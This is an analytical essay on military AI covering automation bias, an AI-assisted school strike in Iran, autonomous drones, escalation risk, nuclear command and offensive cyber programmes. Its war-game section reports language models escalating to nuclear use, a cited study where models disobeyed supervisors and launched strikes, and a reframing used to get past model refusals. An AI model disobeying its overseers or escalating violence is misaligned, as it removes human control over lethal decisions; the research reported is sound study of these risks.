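Reviewers may also defer to the machine, a tendency known as automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how well tested they said the adviser was.

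People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. Task difficulty and self-confidence also made a difference.

Many officers who use targeting software may belong to the middle group, because they know how to operate it but not how it fails. A short training course could even make them trust it more without improving their judgment. However, the participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so the results may not apply to soldiers.

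### The 2026 strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data so that leaders could decide faster. This is not evidence that software chose and attacked a target without a human decision.

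The debate about AI in the war has centred on an attack on the first day, when American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher.

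The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard but had been walled off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to Just Security, a preliminary American inquiry blamed outdated records at the Defense Intelligence Agency. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder.

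At first, officials and former officers played down the role of AI. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the base had probably come from a list of fixed targets that humans had compiled over decades. The military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's full inquiry. They described a chain of failures: old intelligence, a wrong label, too little time and heavy reliance on AI. Maven recommended the site, and some of Cooper's staff trusted its recommendations too much. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says three sources told CNN that the targeting software had displayed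 repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, but that officials ignored them for "expediency".

These accounts can be reconciled. People failed to update a record, Maven recommended the school as a target based on that record, and people in a hurry approved the recommendation. An army without AI could have hit the school from the same list, just as American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after officers misidentified the building. AI may have contributed by making it possible to approve so many targets in a day that nobody checked this one properly. The evidence for that comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October.

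### How jamming leads to autonomous weapons

In Ukraine, much of the pressure for autonomy comes from unreliable radio links. The pilot of a small attack drone watches video from its camera and steers it by radio. The enemy jams the link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The link is also likely to fail during the final dive at a target such as a trench, because the drone drops behind hills and trees.

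Pilots can switch frequencies until the enemy jams the new ones too. Some drones instead trail an optical fibre, which nobody can jam but which limits their range and can snag. The other solution is to put the guidance on board. The pilot still chooses the target, marking a vehicle while the picture is clear, and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres.

If the jamming covers a wider area, the drone also has to navigate to the target area on its own, for instance by comparing the ground below with stored images. It may then lose contact before any target comes into view. At that point it can either abandon the attack or choose a target itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon. Because each step solves a practical problem, an army can end up with autonomous weapons without deciding that machines should choose targets.

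Bondar (2025) estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that on-board guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The estimate did not come from a controlled test, but an improvement even half as large would explain why both armies want on-board guidance.

Software is much worse at finding targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone firm Military Times spoke to said it leaves the final decision to a human. These firms have a reason to sound responsible, but no reason to understate how well their products work. Matviyuk expects automatic targeting to do better in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open, and his company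 is working to reduce the operator's role.

Some drones in use may already choose targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Ukraine's Saker Scout among deployed systems that use AI, and note reports that Russia's Lancet can target autonomously. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence, a wartime enemy of Russia, said that another Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself using a commercial Nvidia processor. Even an accurate inspection of a captured drone can show only what it can do, not how often it attacks without a human or what it hits. There is no reliable count of such attacks.

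### Autonomous Warfare Command and China's drones

Defense Secretary Hegseth announced his plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, calls it the military's 12th combatant command, which would give it the same rank as the headquarters that ran the war in Iran. It would put scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer.

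The team setting up the command calls itself Project Agincourt. Its chief executive, Owen West, is a Marine veteran and former energy trader at Goldman Sachs. Vincent reported that the team wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army or the Navy has over its own affairs. The team plans to discuss these with Congress by the end of December and to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

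The command's name suggests more autonomy than its mission does. Its official task is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying things worth more than the drones used against them. Radio-piloted drones could do that too, but flying thousands at once would require thousands of pilots and enough radio channels for all of them. The Pentagon may therefore move towards autonomy even where nobody is jamming. A drone that chose its own targets would still fall under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons.

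Other armies have reorganised for the same reason. Ukraine created a separate branch for drones in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025.

China is building comparable machines. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the Jetank, a large aircraft that carries a swarm of smaller drones, and the JARI-USV-A, an uncrewed patrol ship. By 2024 China had demonstrated both but not deployed them. In September 2025 it also paraded uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles through Beijing. Observers can learn little from a parade about how autonomous the machines are or how well they would work against an enemy. China last fought a major war in 1979, so its engineers have far less combat data of their own than Ukraine's or Russia's.

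### Why war is harder for AI than commerce

An army may have only a few hundred pictures of a new enemy vehicle for training a targeting model, whereas an online shop has records of millions of purchases. The shop also soon learns which recommendations failed, but an army may never find out whom an air strike killed, and without that information engineers cannot correct the model.

The data also goes out of date. During the Army exercises Probasco studied, soldiers noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it. The process should work this way, but this happened in an exercise, where soldiers can find out what the targets really were. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly adjusting a weapon to suit one test site can make it worse elsewhere. For example, a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in Europe might do badly in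 the tropics.

A model may report high confidence in conditions it handles poorly. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90 percent. "It was confidently wrong," said Daniel Simpson, then a major general, who blamed the training data.

In war, the enemy also tries to make the data misleading. Both sides in Ukraine have put out wooden and inflatable decoys and hidden real vehicles under nets. Spammers try to fool email filters in much the same way, but the company that runs the filter receives millions of examples to learn from and can send out a correction within hours. An army may see a new trick only once before its systems have to recognize it.

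Many commercial systems have a safe way to fail. A self-driving car can pull over, and a bank can hold a payment until someone reviews it. A warship that detects something approaching fast has no such option. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. But if it had been a fighter, waiting could have gotten the crew killed.

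This last difference applies mainly to defence against sudden attack. Attack drones can often break off, though this means losing the drone and perhaps missing the target. A planned strike on a building can usually wait a day while someone checks what is inside, so the military has less excuse for mistakes like the one at Minab.

### Personal data in commercial models

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that governments have worried too much about whether commercial AI could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and too little about armies already using it for surveillance and targeting.

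Khlaaf and colleagues argue that personal information in the training data of commercial models could help an army or a terrorist group draw up a list of targets. Firms train general-purpose models on huge collections of text and images, some of which they copy from the web or buy from data brokers. These collections include details such as where people work and what they do online. Keeping a model's files secret would not solve the problem, because attackers can sometimes extract training data by asking the model the right questions. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to keep both military AI and personal data separate from commercial models.

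They also see a danger for the army that buys such a model. If the military version is adapted from a public one, an enemy can study the public version for weaknesses and then try the same attacks on the military version.

The second danger seems more serious than the first. Lavender, one of their main examples, is not a general-purpose model, as they acknowledge. A state that wants to know where someone sleeps can tap a phone or buy location data, which is more current and precise than anything a model retains from its training. Groups without a spy agency might gain more from what a model retains. For a state, what probably matters more is a model's ability to read records in bulk, which led Anthropic to set its surveillance limit. Removing personal data from the training data would not remove that ability.

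### Could AI targeting save civilian lives?

People make terrible mistakes in war when they are tired, frightened or angry, or when they have too much to read. A machine that checks every target against every available record could catch some of these mistakes. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the attack on the school in Minab. Software that compares old and new satellite images could have spotted the new wall and entrance, and even a search of Iranian business listings found the school. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can also show civilians and targets on the same map, which should make the civilians harder to overlook.

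Albergotti compares targeting software with self-driving cars, which still have terrible accidents but, on balance, fewer fatal ones than human drivers. A weakness of the comparison, which Albergotti partly concedes, is that targeting software lets an army attack far more targets, whereas a self-driving car doesn't make people take ten times as many trips. If an army strikes 100 targets a day and 4 percent are mistakes, it makes 4 mistakes a day. If AI halves the error rate to 2 percent but the army strikes 1,000 targets a day, it makes 20.

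The outcome depends largely on what commanders do with the time AI saves. They could use it to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets, and in Iran they clearly attacked more. That might still save lives overall if it shortened the war, or if precise strikes replaced artillery fire on whole neighbourhoods. Confirming either would require evidence from outside the army that did the bombing.

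Armies could test the claim most directly by comparing civilian deaths, per strike and in total, between similar campaigns with and without AI, using casualty counts from people outside the army. Such comparisons would be rough, because no two wars have the same terrain, weapons or enemy.

Trainers could get a cleaner answer from an experiment in which they hide schools and hospitals in a practice list of targets. They would measure how many the reviewers catch with and without AI advice, and with 20 seconds or 20 minutes per target. If AI helps careful reviewers but makes hurried ones worse, the army would know how much time to give them. Records from real operations could show how often officers reject a recommendation. A rate near zero would suggest they approve whatever the AI recommends, unless its recommendations are almost never wrong.

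The Pentagon has fewer people to do this work than a year ago. In February 2026 Hegseth cut the staff of its centre for protecting civilians by about 90 percent and reduced Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Air Force Times. Bloomberg's sources said that no specialist in civilian harm had assessed the site in Minab before the strike.

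## Escalation between armed states and nuclear decisions

A mistake like the air strike at Minab, which killed people in a war that had already begun, could start a war between two armed states still at peace. AI could make escalation more likely mainly by leaving people less time to find out what has happened.

### How an incident could become a war

Suppose two rival navies, A and B, patrol the same strait with robot boats. A software fault sends one of A's boats towards one of B's frigates at full speed. The frigate's defence system classifies the boat as an attacker and sinks it. A's sensors record an unprovoked shot, and A's targeting software moves B's missile batteries to the top of its list. B's satellites then detect A's launchers preparing to fire. Ten minutes after the fault, each side's software recommends that its commander attack first, and nobody on either side knows that a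 boat malfunctioned.

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) describes how an army whose software detects and responds faster could put pressure on its rivals to hand more decisions to machines, until the fighting moves too quickly for people to control. Chinese scholars have called this point a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar".

Autonomous systems can also be too rigid for a tense peace. A government may tell its forces to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and a human officer can work out what that means when a foreign ship comes too close. A machine follows rules written before the crisis. CNAS argues that leaders who deploy one limit their own options, because it may keep following those rules when they would now prefer something else. This argument is weaker than it was in 2021, since language models can interpret a vague order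 fairly well. But most drones do not carry a language model, and a model's interpretation might still differ from the commander's.

Uncrewed machines sometimes make it easier for leaders to avoid escalation. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, by his own account ten minutes beforehand, because he thought that killing an estimated 150 people was disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. However, leaders may also take risks with uncrewed machines that they would not take with a pilot aboard.

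### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, because automated traders were reacting to each other. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down about 9 percent. According to the regulators' report, an investment fund had used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures, which are contracts whose value follows the stock market. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly sold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

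The programs had followed their rules, but nobody had tested them together. Rival armies cannot test their systems together, because each would have to show the other how its software responds to an attack.

To stop the fall, the futures exchange's computers automatically halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to rise. That evening, stock exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

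No one has the authority to make two opposing armies pause, even briefly, and no one can undo a missile strike. Either government can pause its own forces, but it may fear that the other will use the pause to shoot first. Automated systems can also set each other off in commercial use, but there they are easier to stop.

The comparison with stock trading exaggerates the military danger in one respect. Trades take milliseconds, while ships take hours to move and an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Cyber operations and missile defence come closest to the speed of a stock exchange. In most other kinds of fighting, people would have time to intervene if their governments allowed it.

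### How rare errors add up

Suppose that each alert from a warning system has a small chance, p, of being a dangerous false alarm, meaning one convincing enough to make leaders consider a counter-attack. The chance that one alert causes no such alarm is 1 − p. If the errors are independent, the chance that n alerts cause none is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one dangerous false alarm is therefore

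1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Alerts (n) | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Two rivals whose systems each raise one alert a week would together raise 1,000 alerts in less than ten years. The table also shows that making a system ten times as accurate brings no benefit if the new system raises ten times as many alerts.

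If each alert has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a dangerous false alarm, and officers catch 99 out of 100 of these, the chance that at least one gets past them in 1,000 alerts is about 1 percent. If they have less time and catch only 90 out of 100, the chance rises to about 9.5 percent. Shortening the time for human checks could therefore raise the risk almost tenfold, even if the software became no less accurate.

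The best-known check of this kind took place on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system signalled five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

Nobody outside these programmes knows the real value of p, and it would change over time. Armies lower it by fixing the faults they discover, but a false alarm is more convincing during a crisis, when officers already expect an attack. Training data is even scarcer than for targeting models, and CNAS points out that there may not be enough for rare events such as a nuclear attack. Engineers have to train models on simulated attacks instead, and these models may do badly with something nobody thought to simulate, such as sunlight on clouds.

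### Language models in war games

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether language models escalate conflicts when put in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports 150 simulations, ten for each combination of five models and three scenarios. In each, eight copies of one model governed a country apiece for 14 turns. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

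All five models escalated at the start, even in a scenario where nobody had attacked anyone. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 by the end. GPT-4-Base, a version that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, used nuclear weapons in about 7 percent of its actions and once justified a nuclear attack by writing "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did.

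Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept, and it is now mainly of historical interest because the models are long out of date. No humans played the same game, so we can't tell whether people would have escalated less. But the gap in escalation between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base suggests that ordinary safety training made a large difference.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts in a war game. The 214 national security experts formed 48 teams, which advised the US president in an imaginary crisis near Taiwan. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats surround an American carrier group that has a new AI weapon. In the second of two moves, the weapon misfires and kills Chinese crew members, and the teams have to respond. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating whole teams, with 80 games for each version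 of the set-up.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. The models became more aggressive when they simulated a discussion before answering, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts and made GPT-4o more aggressive than them. The study therefore does not show that models are consistently more aggressive than people.

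The simulated discussions were a poor imitation of human ones. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, and describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices. An army that used these models to rehearse a debate among its leaders would have learned little about how different leaders behave. The study covered only one crisis, its experts leaned towards an American view, and newer models may argue more convincingly.

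### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer and more elaborate game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne also gave nuclear-level actions a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and the opponent saw only the result.

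In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on the battlefield. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes or higher | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
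| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Full nuclear war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of attack or threat, and the accident rule raised that choice to full nuclear war. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had described its planned strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but its opponent had no way of knowing that.

After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only about a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly because it showed restraint. It escalated much further in its eight games with a deadline and won six of them.

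Payne treats these results as a challenge to the idea of a nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using nuclear weapons that has held since 1945. This is hard to accept because the game's rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so conceding usually meant losing ground. A nuclear strike could bring victory and killed nobody. A human who wanted to win might have played much the same way.

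The effect of deadlines suggests that a model can pass a safety test in one setting and behave differently in another. But the scenarios varied along with the deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate their effects. Payne also accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

### How much the set-up matters

*The Prompt War* (2025) argues that games with many rounds become too complex to show what drives a model's choices. Several newer studies use much simpler tests.

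Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to choose one course of action in each of 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording and asked each version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the half of the scenarios that concerned escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model, and nuclear use in less than 2 percent.

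A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent it chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. That gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy, so it isn't necessarily bias. The study has no human answers for comparison. Four of the seven researchers work at Scale AI, which sells AI to the military, though these results are unlikely to help its sales.

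Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on the last round of a board game in which only one side has nuclear weapons. Launching them always wins, and the other side cannot retaliate. Five models launched in most runs whatever the circumstances, even when their side was already winning comfortably. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English but in none in Japanese. Telling it to reason in Japanese had a large effect even when the question was in English. Touchent suggests the difference may arise because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on the victims, but could not check the models' training data.

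Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93 percent of runs in Touchent's game, never deliberately chose full nuclear war in Payne's, and chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions. The tests measured different things, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they show that a single aggression score for a model would be misleading.

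The set-up can also make models more peaceful. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports 320 games in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. A player did best by attacking a peaceful opponent, but both did better if neither attacked than if both did.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
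| Three players | 81% |
| Two players who know when the game ends | 100% |
| Two players who can exchange messages | 42.5% |

These results follow standard theory closely. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in it, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on to the start. Chupilkin warns against applying the percentages to real states. Still, the messages reduced the number of wars even though players could lie in them, which mildly supports keeping rivals talking in a crisis.

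### From a game to a real adviser

None of these experiments measured what a human leader does after receiving a model's advice. The leader might reject a reckless suggestion, or never see it because staff removed it first. A model could also influence a decision without recommending anything, for example by leaving a peaceful option out of a summary.

The prompts in a game may be unrealistic too. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about launching nuclear weapons. A military version of a model might refuse less often, but it would also have its own instructions and access to classified documents, so researchers would have to test that version to know how it behaves.

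The closest evidence about military users comes from a simpler task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated Horowitz and Kahn's target-identification experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 similar members of the public from the original study. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm and less prone to automation bias. This suggests that training may help, although the study could not prove that training caused the difference. Identifying a target is very different from advising a president who has to decide within minutes whether a nuclear attack has begun.

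A better experiment would give experienced officers the same crisis and randomly assign some a model that leans towards escalation, some a model that leans towards restraint, and some no model. If the first two groups made similar choices, how a model plays on its own would matter little to what officers decide. Until someone runs such an experiment, the war games are a good reason to test military models in many settings, but they are not reliable enough to predict how a government that uses those models will act.

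### Where AI could enter nuclear command

A nuclear launch is the last step in a long process, and AI could affect every part of it.

| Task | What AI could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Look for missile launches in satellite and radar data | It reports an attack that is not happening |
| Intelligence | Judge whether a rival is preparing to attack | It mistakes an exercise for preparations |
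| Planning | Draft options and estimate the damage | It omits a restrained option or underestimates deaths |
| Communications | Route messages around damaged or hacked networks | It delays an order, including an order to stop |
| Launch | Decide to fire, or fire without a human order | Nobody can intervene |

In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used a computer model called VRYAN to estimate whether the Soviet Union had become so weak that the United States might launch a nuclear attack. According to an American intelligence review that the government declassified in 2015, the model used about 40,000 weighted pieces of data. By 1984 it put Soviet strength at about 45 percent of America's, close to the level its designers considered dangerous. The model could not launch weapons, but its estimates could add to Soviet leaders' existing fear of an attack.

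American planners are now connecting nuclear systems more closely to the rest of the military. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the Pentagon's plan for linking sensors and forces across all its services. AI is central to interpreting incoming data under the plan, and one of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. AI output could therefore reach the people who give launch orders, although this does not mean that AI will handle the orders themselves.

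Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have required this by law. A ban on AI launch decisions is worth having: Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which models in simulations disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. A ban would also be fairly easy to state, because it concerns a single decision.

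A ban on letting AI make the decision to launch nuclear weapons would still allow AI to inform that decision. Suppose that an AI system wrongly reports 200 incoming missiles, another recommends a counter-attack, and the president agrees. This would not violate the ban, because a human made the decision. By common estimates, an American president would have about ten minutes or less to decide, too little time to question the software in any depth.

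Limits on AI that informs a launch decision would have to work differently from a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons. The United States tries to confirm a missile attack with both infrared satellites and ground radar, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. A government could forbid the use of one AI model to interpret both, since a flaw in the model might produce two false reports that seem to confirm each other. It could also require the system to show officers the original sensor data beside its conclusion. Such limits are harder to write than a ban, because AI may contribute to a decision through something as ordinary as a translation, and too strict a limit would discard useful warnings.

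A few strategists see some value in automating even the launch. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to make retaliation possible if an attack killed its leaders. The Soviets hoped that an enemy who could not prevent retaliation would not attack. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz that suggest automated nuclear threats may be more credible because humans have less control over them. That reduced control would also make a false alarm much more dangerous.

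### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. States protect this ability by hiding some of their weapons on submarines or mobile trucks. An AI system that could find these weapons would weaken deterrence even if it never made a mistake. Careful testing would not reduce this risk, because a more accurate system would be more threatening.

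Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and a rival's AI-guided attack would have a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the launchers' chances are independent, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. The attacker would still run a serious risk of losing a city, so it might not strike even with excellent AI.

The state with the launchers could expect only one missile out of 100 to survive, and it cannot be sure how good the rival's system is. It might therefore spread its launchers out early in a crisis, let junior officers fire them, or prepare to launch as soon as its sensors detect signs of an attack. Each step protects its ability to strike back but makes an accidental war more likely. The danger is greater for a country that hides its weapons in only a few places. Britain usually has just one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol, so an enemy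 who could track that submarine would threaten most of its deterrent.

Such a system would be very hard to build. Seawater blocks light and radar, modern submarines are extremely quiet, and AI cannot recover a sound that the sensors never picked up. Mobile missiles have also been hard to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks without a confirmed kill. Satellites and drones now cover far more ground, and the US military used AI in Iran in 2026 mostly to find unknown or moving targets. But finding some launchers during a war is much easier than finding all of them at the same moment, and their owners can respond with tunnels and decoys.

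A commercial firm may use similar software to count ships or follow trucks. The software endangers deterrence when a state uses it to track another state's nuclear forces, or when the other state believes this is happening.

### How AI could make a crisis safer

Better software might have prevented some of the worst false alarms. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway that resembled an American submarine-launched missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for the first time. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. A system that automatically compared radar tracks with notices of planned launches could have matched the rocket to Norway's notice in seconds.

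AI could also correct people who panic. According to Kahn and colleagues, the computer system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected its answer and shot the plane down. In that case, more trust in the system would have saved everyone on board.

Better intelligence from AI could calm a crisis before there is any warning of an attack. CNAS suggests that AI might make military strength easier to judge, so that fewer leaders start wars they wrongly expect to win. AI could also show that a rival's troops are returning to barracks after an exercise. If software analysed a warning in one minute instead of five, leaders would have four more minutes to think or call the other side.

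Leaders would have to use the saved time to think, unlike the American commanders who used it to attack more targets in Iran. The temptation to do more in the same time is weaker in early warning, because nobody gains from handling more false alarms. Leaders might still use the saved minutes to promise a faster counter-attack, which would cancel the benefit.

Unlike with most military technology, a state has good reason to want its rival's early-warning system to work. An American president is safer if Russian officers can tell a research rocket from a missile. At the end of 1999, when both governments worried that the year-2000 computer bug might cause false alarms, Russian and American officers monitored the same warning data together at a base in Colorado.

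## Dangerous capabilities that states want and firms try to block

AI firms train their commercial models to refuse help with cyberattacks and weapons, and treat a model that is unusually good at either as a hazard. Some military programmes want models with those abilities. Brigadier General Reid Novotny is the chief AI officer of Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) quotes him as saying that part of the military's purpose is "to be less secure and a little bit more dangerous". He also talked about training a model "to go hack an entire country" while sparing its hospitals and schools. He said that the existing rules of war cover such a model and that his command would never release one without a human in control.

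In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous, but it let about 40 organisations use it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one of them was the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and protects American military ones. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* cites a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt the model. The newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers helped with live operations.

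Anthropic was supplying one customer with a capability that it withheld from nearly everyone else. Its usage policy for the Pentagon had allowed offensive cyber operations since before their dispute. The firm objects much more to the wrong people having the capability than to the capability itself.

### How a software flaw becomes a weapon

Most hacking tools start with a mistake in a program that lets an outsider in. If the maker does not know about the mistake, security researchers call it a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Whoever finds it can tell the maker, who writes a patch, or keep quiet and build an exploit, a tool that uses the mistake to break in.

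An agency that keeps a software flaw secret leaves everyone who runs the software exposed. Chinese ministries and American hospitals use much of the same software, so keeping a flaw secret to spy on the ministries also leaves the hospitals open to attack. The agency is betting that nobody else will find the flaw or steal the exploit.

The United States has had a formal procedure for this choice since 2010, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how it works:

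1. The agency that finds a flaw reports it to a secretariat and recommends disclosure or secrecy.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies cannot agree, a review board votes. Its members include the CIA and Cyber Command as well as the State Department and Homeland Security.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to carry it out. If it chooses secrecy, it looks at the flaw again every year, or within a day of learning that criminals or a foreign state are using it.

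Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* notes that the NSA runs the review's secretariat. The NSA is also one of the agencies with the most to gain from keeping flaws secret. The review does not cover flaws that an agency buys under a confidentiality agreement or gets from some foreign partners. Only the duty to report to Congress is set by law. The rest of the process is policy, so a president can change it.

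### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former employees quoted in the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out* said that some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. The agency went on using the exploit for more than five years.

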